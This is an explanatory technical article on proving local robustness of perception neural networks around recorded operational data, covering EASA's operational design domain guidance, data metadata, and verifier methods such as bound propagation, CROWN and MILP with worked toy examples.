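# Formal verification of neural networks by local robustness around operational data: from operational design domain to provable property

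## The method in outline: proving that a network's answer holds near recorded inputs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long used it on conventional software and hardware, and more recently on neural networks. For a network that works from cameras or other sensors, one form of the method starts from operational data, meaning inputs that the sensors recorded in real use. Engineers take a recorded input, describe how conditions could have altered it, and run a program that tries to prove that the network's output stays acceptable under every such alteration. The conditions come from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system, or its learned component, is designed to work. For a camera on an aircraft, the ODD might include daylight, a minimum visibility and a certain amount of sensor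 noise.

### A network as a function, and what a test leaves out

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines a machine learning model as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. For an image network, the input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer before by weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. The most common rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary formula f from n input numbers to m output numbers. Because f is a formula, it can be the subject of a theorem, even if it has millions of terms.

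In classification, the network outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In regression, the output is itself the answer, such as the distance in metres between an aircraft and the taxiway centre line.

Developers normally check such a function by testing: they feed in inputs with known answers and count the errors. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out, a test checks one input vector and leaves the rest of the admissible inputs alone. A toy case makes the gap visible. Let t be a shift in brightness, and let

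m(t) = 1 − 30·ReLU(t) + 60·ReLU(t − 0.05)

be the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Tests at t = −0.1, t = 0 and t = 0.1 all give a lead of exactly 1, which looks like a network untroubled by brightness. Yet between t = 0.033 and t = 0.067 the lead is negative and the answer is wrong.

A few more tests would have found that dip, because the toy example has a single input. A grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024. If each pixel may stay the same or move one grey level up or down, a single image has 3^1024 versions, more than 10^488, which is too many to test. Failures also don't always occur where a tester would look. There are efficient ways to search for adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered inputs that produce a wrong output, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the international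 standard 24029-2 on formal methods for neural networks, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The standard treats the two as complementary.

### Local robustness

The property to prove has three ingredients. The data point x₀ is one recorded input. The perturbation set P(x₀) contains all the varied versions of x₀ that the property covers, x₀ itself included. The accepted set A(x₀) contains the outputs that count as acceptable there. The network f is locally robust at x₀ if

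for every x in P(x₀), f(x) is in A(x₀).

The property must hold for every x in the perturbation set, so a single counterexample, meaning an x whose output lies outside the accepted set, refutes it.

The most widely studied perturbation set is the noise ball, in which each input value may change independently by up to a fixed amount, epsilon. A parametric perturbation set is much narrower because one or a few numbers control the whole change, as when every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount. Local robustness is defined the same way for both. If the property holds on a large perturbation set, it also holds on every smaller set inside it, and a counterexample in the smaller set is also a counterexample in the larger one, so reusing results saves a lot of computing.

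For a classifier with correct class c, the accepted set is all outputs in which c scores higher than every other class. For regression, it is usually the interval of outputs within an output tolerance τ of f(x₀). ISO/IEC allow two forms of the question. The closed form is whether the variation stays under the threshold within limits fixed in advance. The open-ended form is what the largest region is over which the output is stable.

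The accepted set can be defined by the true answer at x₀ or by the network's own answer there. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case*, use the network's own answer, so every perturbed input must receive the same class as the original. Vorobyov and Ilyushin require the correct class. A useless network that returns "no object" for every image satisfies the first definition everywhere, since its answer never changes. A proof of local robustness therefore needs a check against the label at the data point itself. In regression, if the network is wrong by e at the recorded point and its output moves by at most τ over the perturbation set, then its error anywhere in the set is at most e + τ, provided the true value is the same throughout.

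### Why the property starts from a recorded input

Global robustness is the same kind of guarantee for every possible input. It is the stronger result, and it is feasible to prove for some networks. ISO/IEC give the example of air traffic collision avoidance, where the network's inputs are physical quantities and engineers can specify which values are valid in real use. A requirement might be that, whenever the other aircraft is farther away than a certain distance and closing slower than a certain speed, the network must not advise a turn. This translates directly into inequalities on the inputs, and it covers a whole region of the input space without relying on any recorded encounter.

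Nobody has a formula in terms of pixel values for the set of all camera images that show a pedestrian, even though the description is clear to a human reader. One pixel with brightness 0.4 means nothing by itself. If engineers had a formula that picked out the pedestrians, they could use it in place of the network.

An engineer can't define a pedestrian in pixels, but can label a recorded picture as showing one and state that it would still show one if it were slightly darker. A formula can describe the slightly darker versions of that picture. ISO/IEC give the example of an image that a network correctly classifies as a car. The property requires the network to give the same label to every image made by rotating the original within 5 degrees.

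The claim that the altered image still shows a pedestrian is an assumption that the mathematics does not check. Hardly anyone would dispute it for a rotation of 5 degrees, but it is false for a change in brightness large enough to turn the whole image white. Whoever chooses the perturbation set therefore assumes that the original label is correct for every image in it.

Starting from a recorded image leaves less to model than starting from a simulated one, because the recording already contains the effects of the actual lens, sensor and scenery. Only the variation around it needs a model.

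The guarantee is local, which ISO/IEC call a drawback because it applies to the sample under test and does not extend to other samples in the dataset. A proof about one photographed car does not cover a second car, or the same car photographed from ten metres further back, unless those images lie inside the perturbation set.

Apart from the missing formulas, the global version can't replace the local one for classifiers because labels have borders. Suppose pixel values vary continuously and an image of a person blends gradually into an image of empty tarmac. If the classifier gives the two images different labels, the label has to change somewhere along the way. An image right beside that border has neighbours with a different label, however small the permitted change, so the classifier can't keep its label stable around every input. A usable global property for a classifier has to make exceptions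 near the borders or concern the scores instead of the label.

Fault detection in the reaction wheels that turn a satellite falls in between. Longuet and colleagues studied two small networks for this task that take histograms of changes in friction as input. Those numbers have a physical meaning, and the team went beyond individual data points and defined whole sets of inputs for which the classification is certain. For raw images, recorded data remains the practical starting point.

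### Five steps, with a camera on a taxiway

ISO/IEC describe the classical use of formal methods as three tasks: modelling the system precisely, stating the requirement mathematically, and using a formal method to determine whether the system meets it. For a network with sensors, the second task is by far the hardest, because a description of weather and light must be translated into a set of pixel values. At the end, many small proofs must also be combined to support one claim. The method therefore has five steps.

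One example is a prototype Airbus network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft, which Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. Airbus had collected video on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxi, take-off and landing. The network takes a small grey-scale image, cropped around one object, and assigns it to one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person, or negative (no object). Airbus did not intend this network for real use.

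1. Describe the domain. The engineers write down the ODD parameters, each one a measurable condition with its allowed range. For a taxiway camera the list might hold the time of day, the height of the sun, the visibility, the state of the tarmac and the noise of the sensor.

2. Select data points. From the recorded video they take images that represent the domain, each with a label. Elboher and colleagues kept only the test images that the network already classified correctly. An image that the network gets wrong as recorded needs no proof, since it is a failure already, and it belongs in the error count.

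3. Build the perturbation sets. Around an image of a person on the taxiway, the engineers define the variations that the domain allows. Elboher and colleagues used noise, brightness and contrast. A cloud passing over the sun might become a shift of all pixels by the same amount, up to some limit. Here the ODD turns into mathematics, and the fit is rarely exact: the domain description is in degrees of sun height, the perturbation set is in pixel values, and somebody has to justify the conversion.

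4. Run the verifier. This program receives the network, the perturbation set and the accepted set, which for this image means that "person" has the highest score. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no decision. A counterexample is an image that the engineers can open and look at. If it shows a clearly visible person whom the network classifies as "negative", the network has a defect. If it is so dark that no human would recognise anyone, the perturbation set was too generous and step 3 needs another look.

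5. Combine the results. Repeating step 4 over all the data points gives a verified rate, the share of them for which the verifier proved local robustness. The engineers can break it down by ODD parameter, to see for instance whether proofs fail more often when the sun is low. Going from this rate to a claim about the whole domain takes a further argument, because each proof covers only the surroundings of one image.

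Only the fourth step is automatic. A verifier can prove that the network still answers "person" after a brightness shift of 0.1, but it cannot determine whether a shift of 0.1 represents the effect of clouds.

### "Stability" and "robustness"

The words for all this differ between regulators and researchers, and the same word can mean two things.

Verification researchers call the formal property defined above "local robustness", whatever the perturbation set contains. EASA's concept paper on machine learning distinguishes stability from robustness by the cause of the change in input. Stability concerns small fluctuations, such as sensor noise. Robustness is the broader ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions, and the paper's robustness objective concerns adverse conditions: snow and fog for a camera, rare cases at the edges of the ODD, inputs from outside the training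 distribution, and deliberate attacks. A proof that a classification holds under modelled fog or sensor noise establishes local robustness in either case, but in EASA's terms the fog proof is evidence about robustness in adverse conditions, while the noise proof is evidence of stability.

ISO/IEC use the words in a third way, with robustness as the general term and stability, the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, as one of several properties under it. Longuet and colleagues note that the draft of ED-324, the coming aviation standard for machine learning, also calls local robustness "stability". EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on that draft until mid-September 2025.

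EASA's formula for stability deserves a careful reading. It requires that

‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

for inputs x and x′ in the input space X. The double bars measure the size of a difference. The Greek letters are the reverse of what most verification papers use: here δ limits the change in the input and ε the change in the output, whereas researchers normally write ε for the input. More importantly, the formula has no data point in it. If x and x′ range over the whole of X, this is a global property, a good deal stronger than anything that proofs around recorded images deliver. To get the local version, one fixes x at a recorded input x₀ and lets only x′ vary. EASA is aware of the gap. It mentions formal methods as a promising means of showing robustness in adverse conditions, and adds that current research seems to confine them to local evaluations.

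That wording comes from the second issue of the concept paper. EASA (2026) dates that issue to March 2024 and a proposed third issue to 3 June 2026.

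## How an operational design domain is written down and tied to recorded data

### From road vehicles to aircraft

The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. The standards body SAE International defines it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation, as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. For example, a motorway driving system might work only on divided roads, in dry weather, at up to 130 km/h, and the driver has to drive in all other conditions.

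ISO 34503 (2023) gives the car industry a common way to write down operating conditions. It arranges them in a tree with three main branches: scenery (roads, junctions and fixed structures), environmental conditions (weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). Each branch divides further until an engineer can attach a value to it, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) credits this hierarchy with making the conditions easier to standardise. The shipping and railway industries have adapted the idea.

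Car makers usually develop an ODD from scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in. Aviation adopted the term but starts from the data that a model will receive in operation, as described in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). This suits formal verification better because local robustness concerns one input and its variations, whereas a scenario unfolds over time and involves several actors.

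### Two levels: the system and its learned component

EASA splits the concept in two. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work. The ODD is a more detailed set of conditions for the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the part of the system that contains the network. What a car maker calls an ODD is therefore closest to EASA's OD, and Werner and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

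The OD is part of the concept of operations, which describes the system's use from the users' point of view. Aircraft makers have always recorded operating conditions at this level. EASA added the second level because the first is too coarse for choosing data and training a model. "Daytime, in good visibility" may be enough for a pilot's manual, but an engineer needs to know how dark an image may be.

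One of EASA's worked examples is a visual landing system by the company Daedalean, which finds a runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. Its OD parameters include altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, which describe the image and don't apply to the aircraft as a whole. Blur from a vibrating camera would be another such parameter.

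The ranges at the two levels may differ. EASA lets developers choose a narrower range for the ODD, for instance stricter weather limits, if the network performs well enough only there. Another part of the system, or the pilot, must then handle the remaining conditions, which no proof about the network covers. In exceptional cases the ODD range may be wider, because training on a broader range can improve performance.

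An ODD in EASA's sense has more to it than a list of ranges. It also includes the distribution of each parameter, meaning how often its values occur, and the dependencies between parameters. If p = (p₁, …, pₖ) is a list of values for the k parameters, the permitted combinations form a set

D = {p : aᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, and p satisfies the dependencies}.

Without the last condition, D is a box, but real domains rarely are. The speeds at which an aircraft can fly depend on its altitude, and a taxiway camera might need a visibility of 3,000 metres when the sun is low but only 1,500 metres when the sun is high. Treating such an ODD as a box includes combinations of values that the designers ruled out.

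The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is a property that a person or a machine can distinguish by quantity or quality, so it is much the same as an ODD parameter and may be a category or a number. However, ISO/IEC's domain consists of inputs, such as images, whereas EASA's ODD consists of conditions. One combination of conditions corresponds to an enormous number of images, since the same sun and visibility can go with any scene. EASA remarks that nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds.

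### An ODD table for a taxiway camera

The table below shows an example ODD for a network that classifies objects on a taxiway. The ranges are invented, but the mix of entries is typical.

| ODD parameter | Unit | Range | How measured | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | degrees above horizon | 5 to 60 | calculated from time and position | number |
| Visibility | metres | 1,500 or more | airport weather report | number |
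| Mean image brightness | grey levels (0 to 255) | 40 to 210 | calculated from the image | number |
| Sensor noise | grey levels (standard deviation) | 0 to 4 | calibration of the camera | number |
| Distance to object | metres | 10 to 150 | laser rangefinder | number |
| Precipitation | – | dry, light rain | airport weather report | category |
| Tarmac surface | – | dry, damp | no sensor; a person labels the image | category, not logged |
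| Dirt or drops on the lens | per cent of lens area | 0 to 2 | no sensor | number, not logged |

Only two of these rows, brightness and noise, are in the units of the image, so they convert easily into a perturbation set. Converting sun elevation first requires a model of light, shadow and glare.

Categories cause a different problem, because a verifier works on sets of numbers and the table doesn't describe what lies between "dry" and "damp". The engineers can collect recordings for each category and run separate proofs around them, or replace the category with a quantity, such as surface reflectance. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, must be defined in words, and it wants experts to review those entries, along with the ranges and the dependencies.

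If no sensor on the aircraft measures dirt on the lens, nobody can check whether a recording lies within the 2 per cent limit in the last row, or whether the aircraft has left its ODD in flight. This is true even though the last row, like the first, has a unit and a range.

EASA sets objectives for defining an OD and an ODD but prescribes no method. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), offer one in five steps, each producing a document that the next step uses:

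1. Write the concept of operations, with scenarios that include situations outside the design conditions.
2. Define the OD in a table.
3. Break the system down into functions and identify those that a learned component will perform.
4. Derive the ODD of that component, with ranges and distributions.
5. Use the ODD to inform the component's architecture, above all the choice of inputs.

The team tried this on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress very large tables of precomputed data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. This is encouraging, but collision avoidance is a favourable case because an ODD parameter can itself be a network input. For a system that uses a camera, step 4 produces a table like the one above, and how to relate that table to pixels is still an open question. Werner and colleagues also say that their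 framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and can't support a complete safety argument alone.

### What EASA wants shown across the ODD

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, from 2024, contains numbered objectives. Most have an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence EASA expects. Much of the detail about edge cases, fog and pairs of parameters is in these descriptions. The objectives distinguish the trained model from the inference model, which is the trained model converted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

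| Objective | Subject | What the developer should show | Conditions to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | trained model | stability when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise | the whole ODD, including singular points, edge cases and corner cases |
| LM-13 | trained model | robustness in adverse conditions | edge and corner cases such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the training distribution, adversarial inputs |
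| LM-16 | trained model | completeness of the verification | all pairs of ODD parameters for performance; the whole ODD for stability |
| IMP-09 | inference model | stability, as in LM-12 | throughout the ODD, including singular points, edge cases and corner cases |
| IMP-10 | inference model | robustness in adverse conditions | edge or corner cases such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the training distribution |
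| IMP-12 | AI/ML constituent | completeness of the verification | all pairs of ODD parameters for performance |
| DM-08 | data sets | suitability of the ODD and the data | the whole ODD, by the test data |

Two objectives, LM-02 and LM-11, come before these. Under LM-02, the developer sets acceptable levels of stability in advance, and EASA adds that the perturbation size should be representative of the ODD. This is probably the most important sentence in the document for formal verification, because it rules out choosing an epsilon merely because the verifier can handle it. LM-11 concerns the stability of the training procedure, meaning whether small changes in the training data lead to a very different network, so local robustness is not relevant to it.

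EASA defines an edge case as a situation in which one ODD parameter has a rare value, and a corner case as one in which at least two parameters do. What counts as rare depends on how often a value occurs, regardless of where it falls in its range. For example, a sun elevation of 6 degrees is at the end of the range in the table, but it is common for an airline that flies mostly at dawn.

LM-16 sets much stricter requirements for stability than for performance. If the ranges of eight parameters are each divided into five bands, there are 28 pairs of parameters and 25 combinations of bands per pair, or 700 combinations in total. Each recording has a value for all eight parameters, so it covers 28 of these combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen recordings can cover all 700. The full grid has 5⁸ = 390,625 cells. Even a recording in every cell would not cover the whole ODD in the strict sense,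 since each cell contains a continuum of conditions and countless scenes. Measuring this coverage is a separate problem.

Converting the trained model into the inference model can change the arithmetic, for instance to numbers with fewer digits, so a proof about the trained model does not automatically hold for the inference model. Under Objective IMP-06, the developer verifies that the conversion preserved the model's properties. EASA expects this to require specific methods and gives formal methods as an example. The developer can also run the verifier directly on the inference model.

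EASA's own worked example falls well short of this. For LM-12 and LM-13, its account of the landing system refers to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, and to an analysis of how network errors affect the estimate of the aircraft's position. Both are useful to an engineer, but neither demonstrates stability over the ODD. EASA says its use cases need not fulfil every objective, and the landing system shows how little practice there was to draw on in 2024.

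### Where the rules stand

The Concept Paper is non-binding guidance that EASA offers for early projects until formal rules are available. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposed third issue until 12 August 2026. That issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a human may be absent. It is the last Concept Paper in EASA's current plan.

EASA is developing the formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published the first Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the section of the EU AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. These specifications are generic. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second notice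 would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for individual parts of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed the first notice among its recent work but did not mention a second, which suggests that the second had not yet been published.

The industry standard has also been slow. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Kaakai, whose data-centric account of the ODD is described above, co-chairs the EUROCAE working group. Werner and colleagues report that the draft's notion of a component-level ODD resembles EASA's. EUROCAE at one point gave a target publication date of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE later listed the document as a draft due on 30 June 2026. EUROCAE's target date for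 a companion report with supporting information is 30 June 2027, so developers will probably have to read the standard without that information for some time.

### Attaching ODD values to each recording

Metadata ties each data point x₀ to the ODD. It is a set of values p₀, stored with x₀, that describes the conditions in which the camera took the image. For the taxiway camera, p₀ would contain an entry for every row of the table. Some entries can be calculated from the recording. The time and position determine the sun's elevation, and the pixels determine the brightness. Other entries come from outside sources, such as the airport's weather report, which an engineer matches to each frame. Someone has to fill in the rest by looking at the image.

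These values also need quality control. EASA expects requirements on accuracy, resolution, integrity and origin for each type of data that represents an ODD parameter. Visibility labels, for example, can be wrong because airports typically issue a routine weather report only every half hour or hour, with one main visibility figure for the whole aerodrome. If a camera passes through a patch of fog between two reports, its frames can be labelled with a visibility of 5,000 metres even though the far end of the taxiway is hidden.

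In ordinary testing, such errors make the statistics less accurate. In formal verification they also distort the perturbation sets, because p₀ determines how far conditions can vary before they leave the ODD. Suppose the lower limit for visibility is 1,500 metres, and an engineer wants to prove that the classification survives a loss of 1,000 metres. The engineer needs p₀ to know whether the reduced visibility is still inside the ODD. For an image recorded at 8,000 metres, every variation up to that loss stays inside. For one recorded at 2,000 metres, the full loss reduces visibility to 1,000 metres, which is outside the ODD, so a counterexample found there would not be a defect under the stated requirement.

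An engineer should be able to follow the links in both directions. Starting from an ODD parameter, the engineer finds the recordings that represent it, the perturbation sets that vary it and the results of the proofs. If nothing is linked to the parameter, the evidence has a gap. Starting from a proof, the engineer finds the recording, its ODD values and the ODD entry that justifies the size of the perturbation, which otherwise has no stated justification. EASA's objectives cover parts of both directions. Developers should trace ODD parameters to the OD, and trace data sets back to the source data so that others can reproduce every operation in between. When the ODD changes, as it often does during development, the engineer can use the same links to find which proofs to repeat.

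In the landing system, the developers convert the raw images to a standard colour format and may also adjust colour, brightness and contrast. They record the changes made to each image. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a stored image's brightness came from the weather or from editing. A perturbation that represents a change in daylight should also be applied to the raw image, before any adjustment, because the adjustment may amplify the change or cancel part of it.

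### Whether the recordings are complete

EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in real use. These goals conflict for rare conditions, because a representative data set includes them only as often as they occur, while a complete one must include enough of them to support a judgement.

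*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports on two years of research for EASA into how developers could assess such qualities. The team, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, finished in May 2024. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references. It then tested the most promising methods on small data sets, on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks: collision avoidance, inspecting aircraft for damage, and transcribing air traffic control speech.

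No method was good enough to use alone. Most of the tools were not built to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate the effect of even some of the factors. All of them needed rigorous analysis by experts. The methods gave results for tables of numbers and for images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech yielded nothing helpful. Galibert and colleagues still call the results encouraging and dismiss few of the methods. They recommend using the ODD to specify the data in advance and using feedback from the trained model to find what the data lack.

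In formal verification, the choice of data points therefore rests on expert judgement, even when the proofs around those points are rigorous. A verifier can prove robustness at every point in a data set that omits half the operational design domain.

### Common faults in the recordings

Missing weather labels are the most ordinary fault. A video archive may have exact times and positions but no weather, because nobody expected to need it. Engineers can often recover visibility and rain from old airport reports, but not the state of the tarmac. EASA mentions filling gaps with the data set's average as a general way to treat missing values, but this is dangerous for ODD metadata because a frame recorded in thick fog would be given an ordinary visibility and pass as a normal data point. EASA calls an erroneous value that falls inside the ODD an inlier, and gives the example of a temperature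 in Fahrenheit recorded as Celsius. A clock set to local time instead of universal time would cause the same kind of error in the sun's elevation.

Sometimes the label is correct but the table is missing a parameter. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fits every existing parameter but would have counted as outside the ODD, as it should, if the developers had thought of one more. De-icing fluid running across the lens would be an example if the table had no entry for the lens. Checking data against the existing table can't reveal this, so somebody has to look at the images.

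Few recordings come from the edges of the domain. Suppose visibility is below 3,000 metres in 2 per cent of the recordings and the sun is below 10 degrees in 5 per cent. If the two were independent, a set of 10,000 images would contain about ten with both. Proofs around ten images provide little evidence about what may be the most dangerous part of the ODD. Crews also delay or cancel flights in bad weather, which makes such recordings even rarer. EASA allows developers to add altered or synthetic images, but it wants test data to come ideally from real recordings, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate.

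Near-duplicate frames have the opposite effect, as they make a data set look larger than it is. A camera that takes ten frames a second during an eight-minute taxi produces 4,800 images of one airport, in one kind of weather, with the same few vehicles. If the verifier proves local robustness for one of these frames, it will often succeed for its neighbours too, and the verified rate then mostly reflects a single trip. Statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. With n images in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between the results within a group, the images are worth about

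n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 trips with 50 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 5,000 images carry about as much information as 111.

Duplicates also undermine the separation between training and test data. EASA defines two data sets as independent if they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence. Two consecutive frames meet the first condition because they are different files, but they fail the second. The developers of the landing system therefore split their data by whole landings and runways, so that the test set would include runways not used in training. For the taxiway camera, the equivalent is to assign each whole trip to one data set and pick a few well-spaced frames from each trip as data points for the verifier.

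## How a verifier proves or refutes one property

### What goes in and what comes out

A verifier reads one file containing the trained network and another containing the property. The network is usually in ONNX, an exchange format that most machine learning software can write, and the property is usually in VNN-LIB, a small logical language made for this purpose. In the simplest case, the property file gives lower and upper limits for each input value and a few linear inequalities on the outputs. The input limits together form a box, and a noise ball is one such box.

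The file describes a failure, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. For a taxiway image that shows a person, a failure is an input inside the box for which another class scores at least as high as "person". "Unsat" means no such input exists, so the property is proved. "Sat" means the verifier found one, which it returns as a counterexample. "Unknown" or a timeout leaves the property undecided.

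Every condition in an ODD must be expressed in this format, but a condition such as "light rain" does not translate directly into a box. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that handle this problem in different ways. One benchmark puts a second network, which shears the picture of a digit, in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The box then limits the numbers that control the shear instead of the pixels. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches as a camera moves, and gives the verifier only those limits. The resulting box also contains many pictures that no camera movement could produce, so a counterexample may be an impossible image. Yet the movements covered are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Version 2.0 of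 VNN-LIB, released in 2026, is less restrictive and allows linear constraints that link several values, non-linear operations, and properties that involve more than one network.

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a proof method sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but incomplete. Soundness matters more for safety evidence, because a false proof hides a defect, while incompleteness only leaves some true statements unproved.

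### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

m = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.4

The output m is the correct class's score minus the rival class's score, so the classification is correct when m is positive. At the data point (0.6, 0.4), h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.5, which gives m = 0.5.

If each input can vary by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The crudest method passes these intervals through the network one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₂. The margin is therefore at least 2·0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. This bound neither proves nor refutes the property, because the true minimum could be anywhere at or above −0.1.

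The estimate is too pessimistic because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. No single input gives both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.3, since h₁ falls to 0 only when x₂ = 0.5 and h₂ falls to 0.3 only when x₂ = 0.3.

Keeping the algebra avoids this mistake. Neither ReLU receives a negative value anywhere in the box, so both pass their values on unchanged, and

m = 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.4 = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.9.

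A linear formula reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, here (0.5, 0.5), where m = 0.1. The margin is therefore positive for every input in the box, which proves local robustness.

### Bound propagation

Both calculations are forms of bound propagation. The first is interval bound propagation. For a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the limits on the outputs are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

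where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. This costs little more than running the network, but the pessimism accumulates from layer to layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside digit classifiers with intervals. In a network with four hidden layers the final limits moved by up to 5.6, and in one with six by up to 792.

The second calculation is the idea behind CROWN, the most widely used linear method. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer with a linear formula in the values of the layer before, until only the inputs are left. The difficulty is a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

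λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1.

This difficulty arises in the toy network when the radius of the noise ball grows to 0.14. Now x₁ lies between 0.46 and 0.74 and x₂ between 0.26 and 0.54, so x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.08 to 0.48. With λ = 1, the lower bound on the margin is again 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.9, but its minimum is now −0.06, which leaves the property undecided. With λ = 0.5, the bound becomes 2x₁ − 0.9, whose minimum is 0.02, so the proof succeeds. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by adjusting λ separately for each neuron in small steps.

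These methods are sound but incomplete. In the toy network, the best slope happens to give the exact minimum of the margin. In a large network, thousands of ReLUs may each need two lines, and the gaps between the lines and the true function can add up to more than the margin, even with the best slopes.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. If it had kept λ = 1 in the last example, it could split the inputs into those with x₁ ≥ x₂, where the first ReLU returns its input unchanged, and those with x₁ < x₂, where it returns zero.

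In the first case m = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.9 exactly, yet the minimum over the box is still −0.06, at (0.46, 0.54). That point doesn't belong to the case, because its x₁ is smaller than its x₂. Splitting helps only if the bound makes use of the condition x₁ ≥ x₂. A method called β-CROWN subtracts the condition from the bound, multiplied by a number β that is zero or more. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative here,

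m ≥ 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.9 − β(x₁ − x₂),

and with β = 1 the right-hand side is 2x₁ − 0.9, which is at least 0.02. In the second case m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, and subtracting x₂ − x₁ gives the same result. The two cases cover the whole box, so the property holds.

Each split doubles the number of cases, so splitting 30 neurons gives more than a billion. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by no longer splitting a branch once its bound is positive. They also choose carefully which neuron to split next, and process up to hundreds of thousands of open cases together on a graphics processor (GPU).

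A verifier can also divide the input box into smaller boxes. This works well for a network with five inputs, or for a disturbance that one number controls. It is infeasible for a noise ball around an image with 3,072 input values, since halving each input's range once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

### Exact solvers

The other way to get a definite answer is to translate the whole problem for a general-purpose solver. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows the usual translation into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU, with input z between l and u and output h, gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

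h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. The solver adds the condition that describes a failure and searches for values that satisfy both that condition and the constraints.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the same either-or choices as logical statements. It guesses whether some of them are true or false, checks whether the remaining arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, and backtracks if they can't. NeuralSAT, a verifier built on this principle, also records each impossible combination so it doesn't explore it again.

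For the toy network with a noise ball of 0.16, such a solver would find the point (0.44, 0.44). There h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.38, so the margin is −0.02 and the network's answer is wrong. All four corners of the box have a positive margin, so testing only the corners would miss this failure. The exact noise limit for this data point is 0.15, where the smallest margin is zero.

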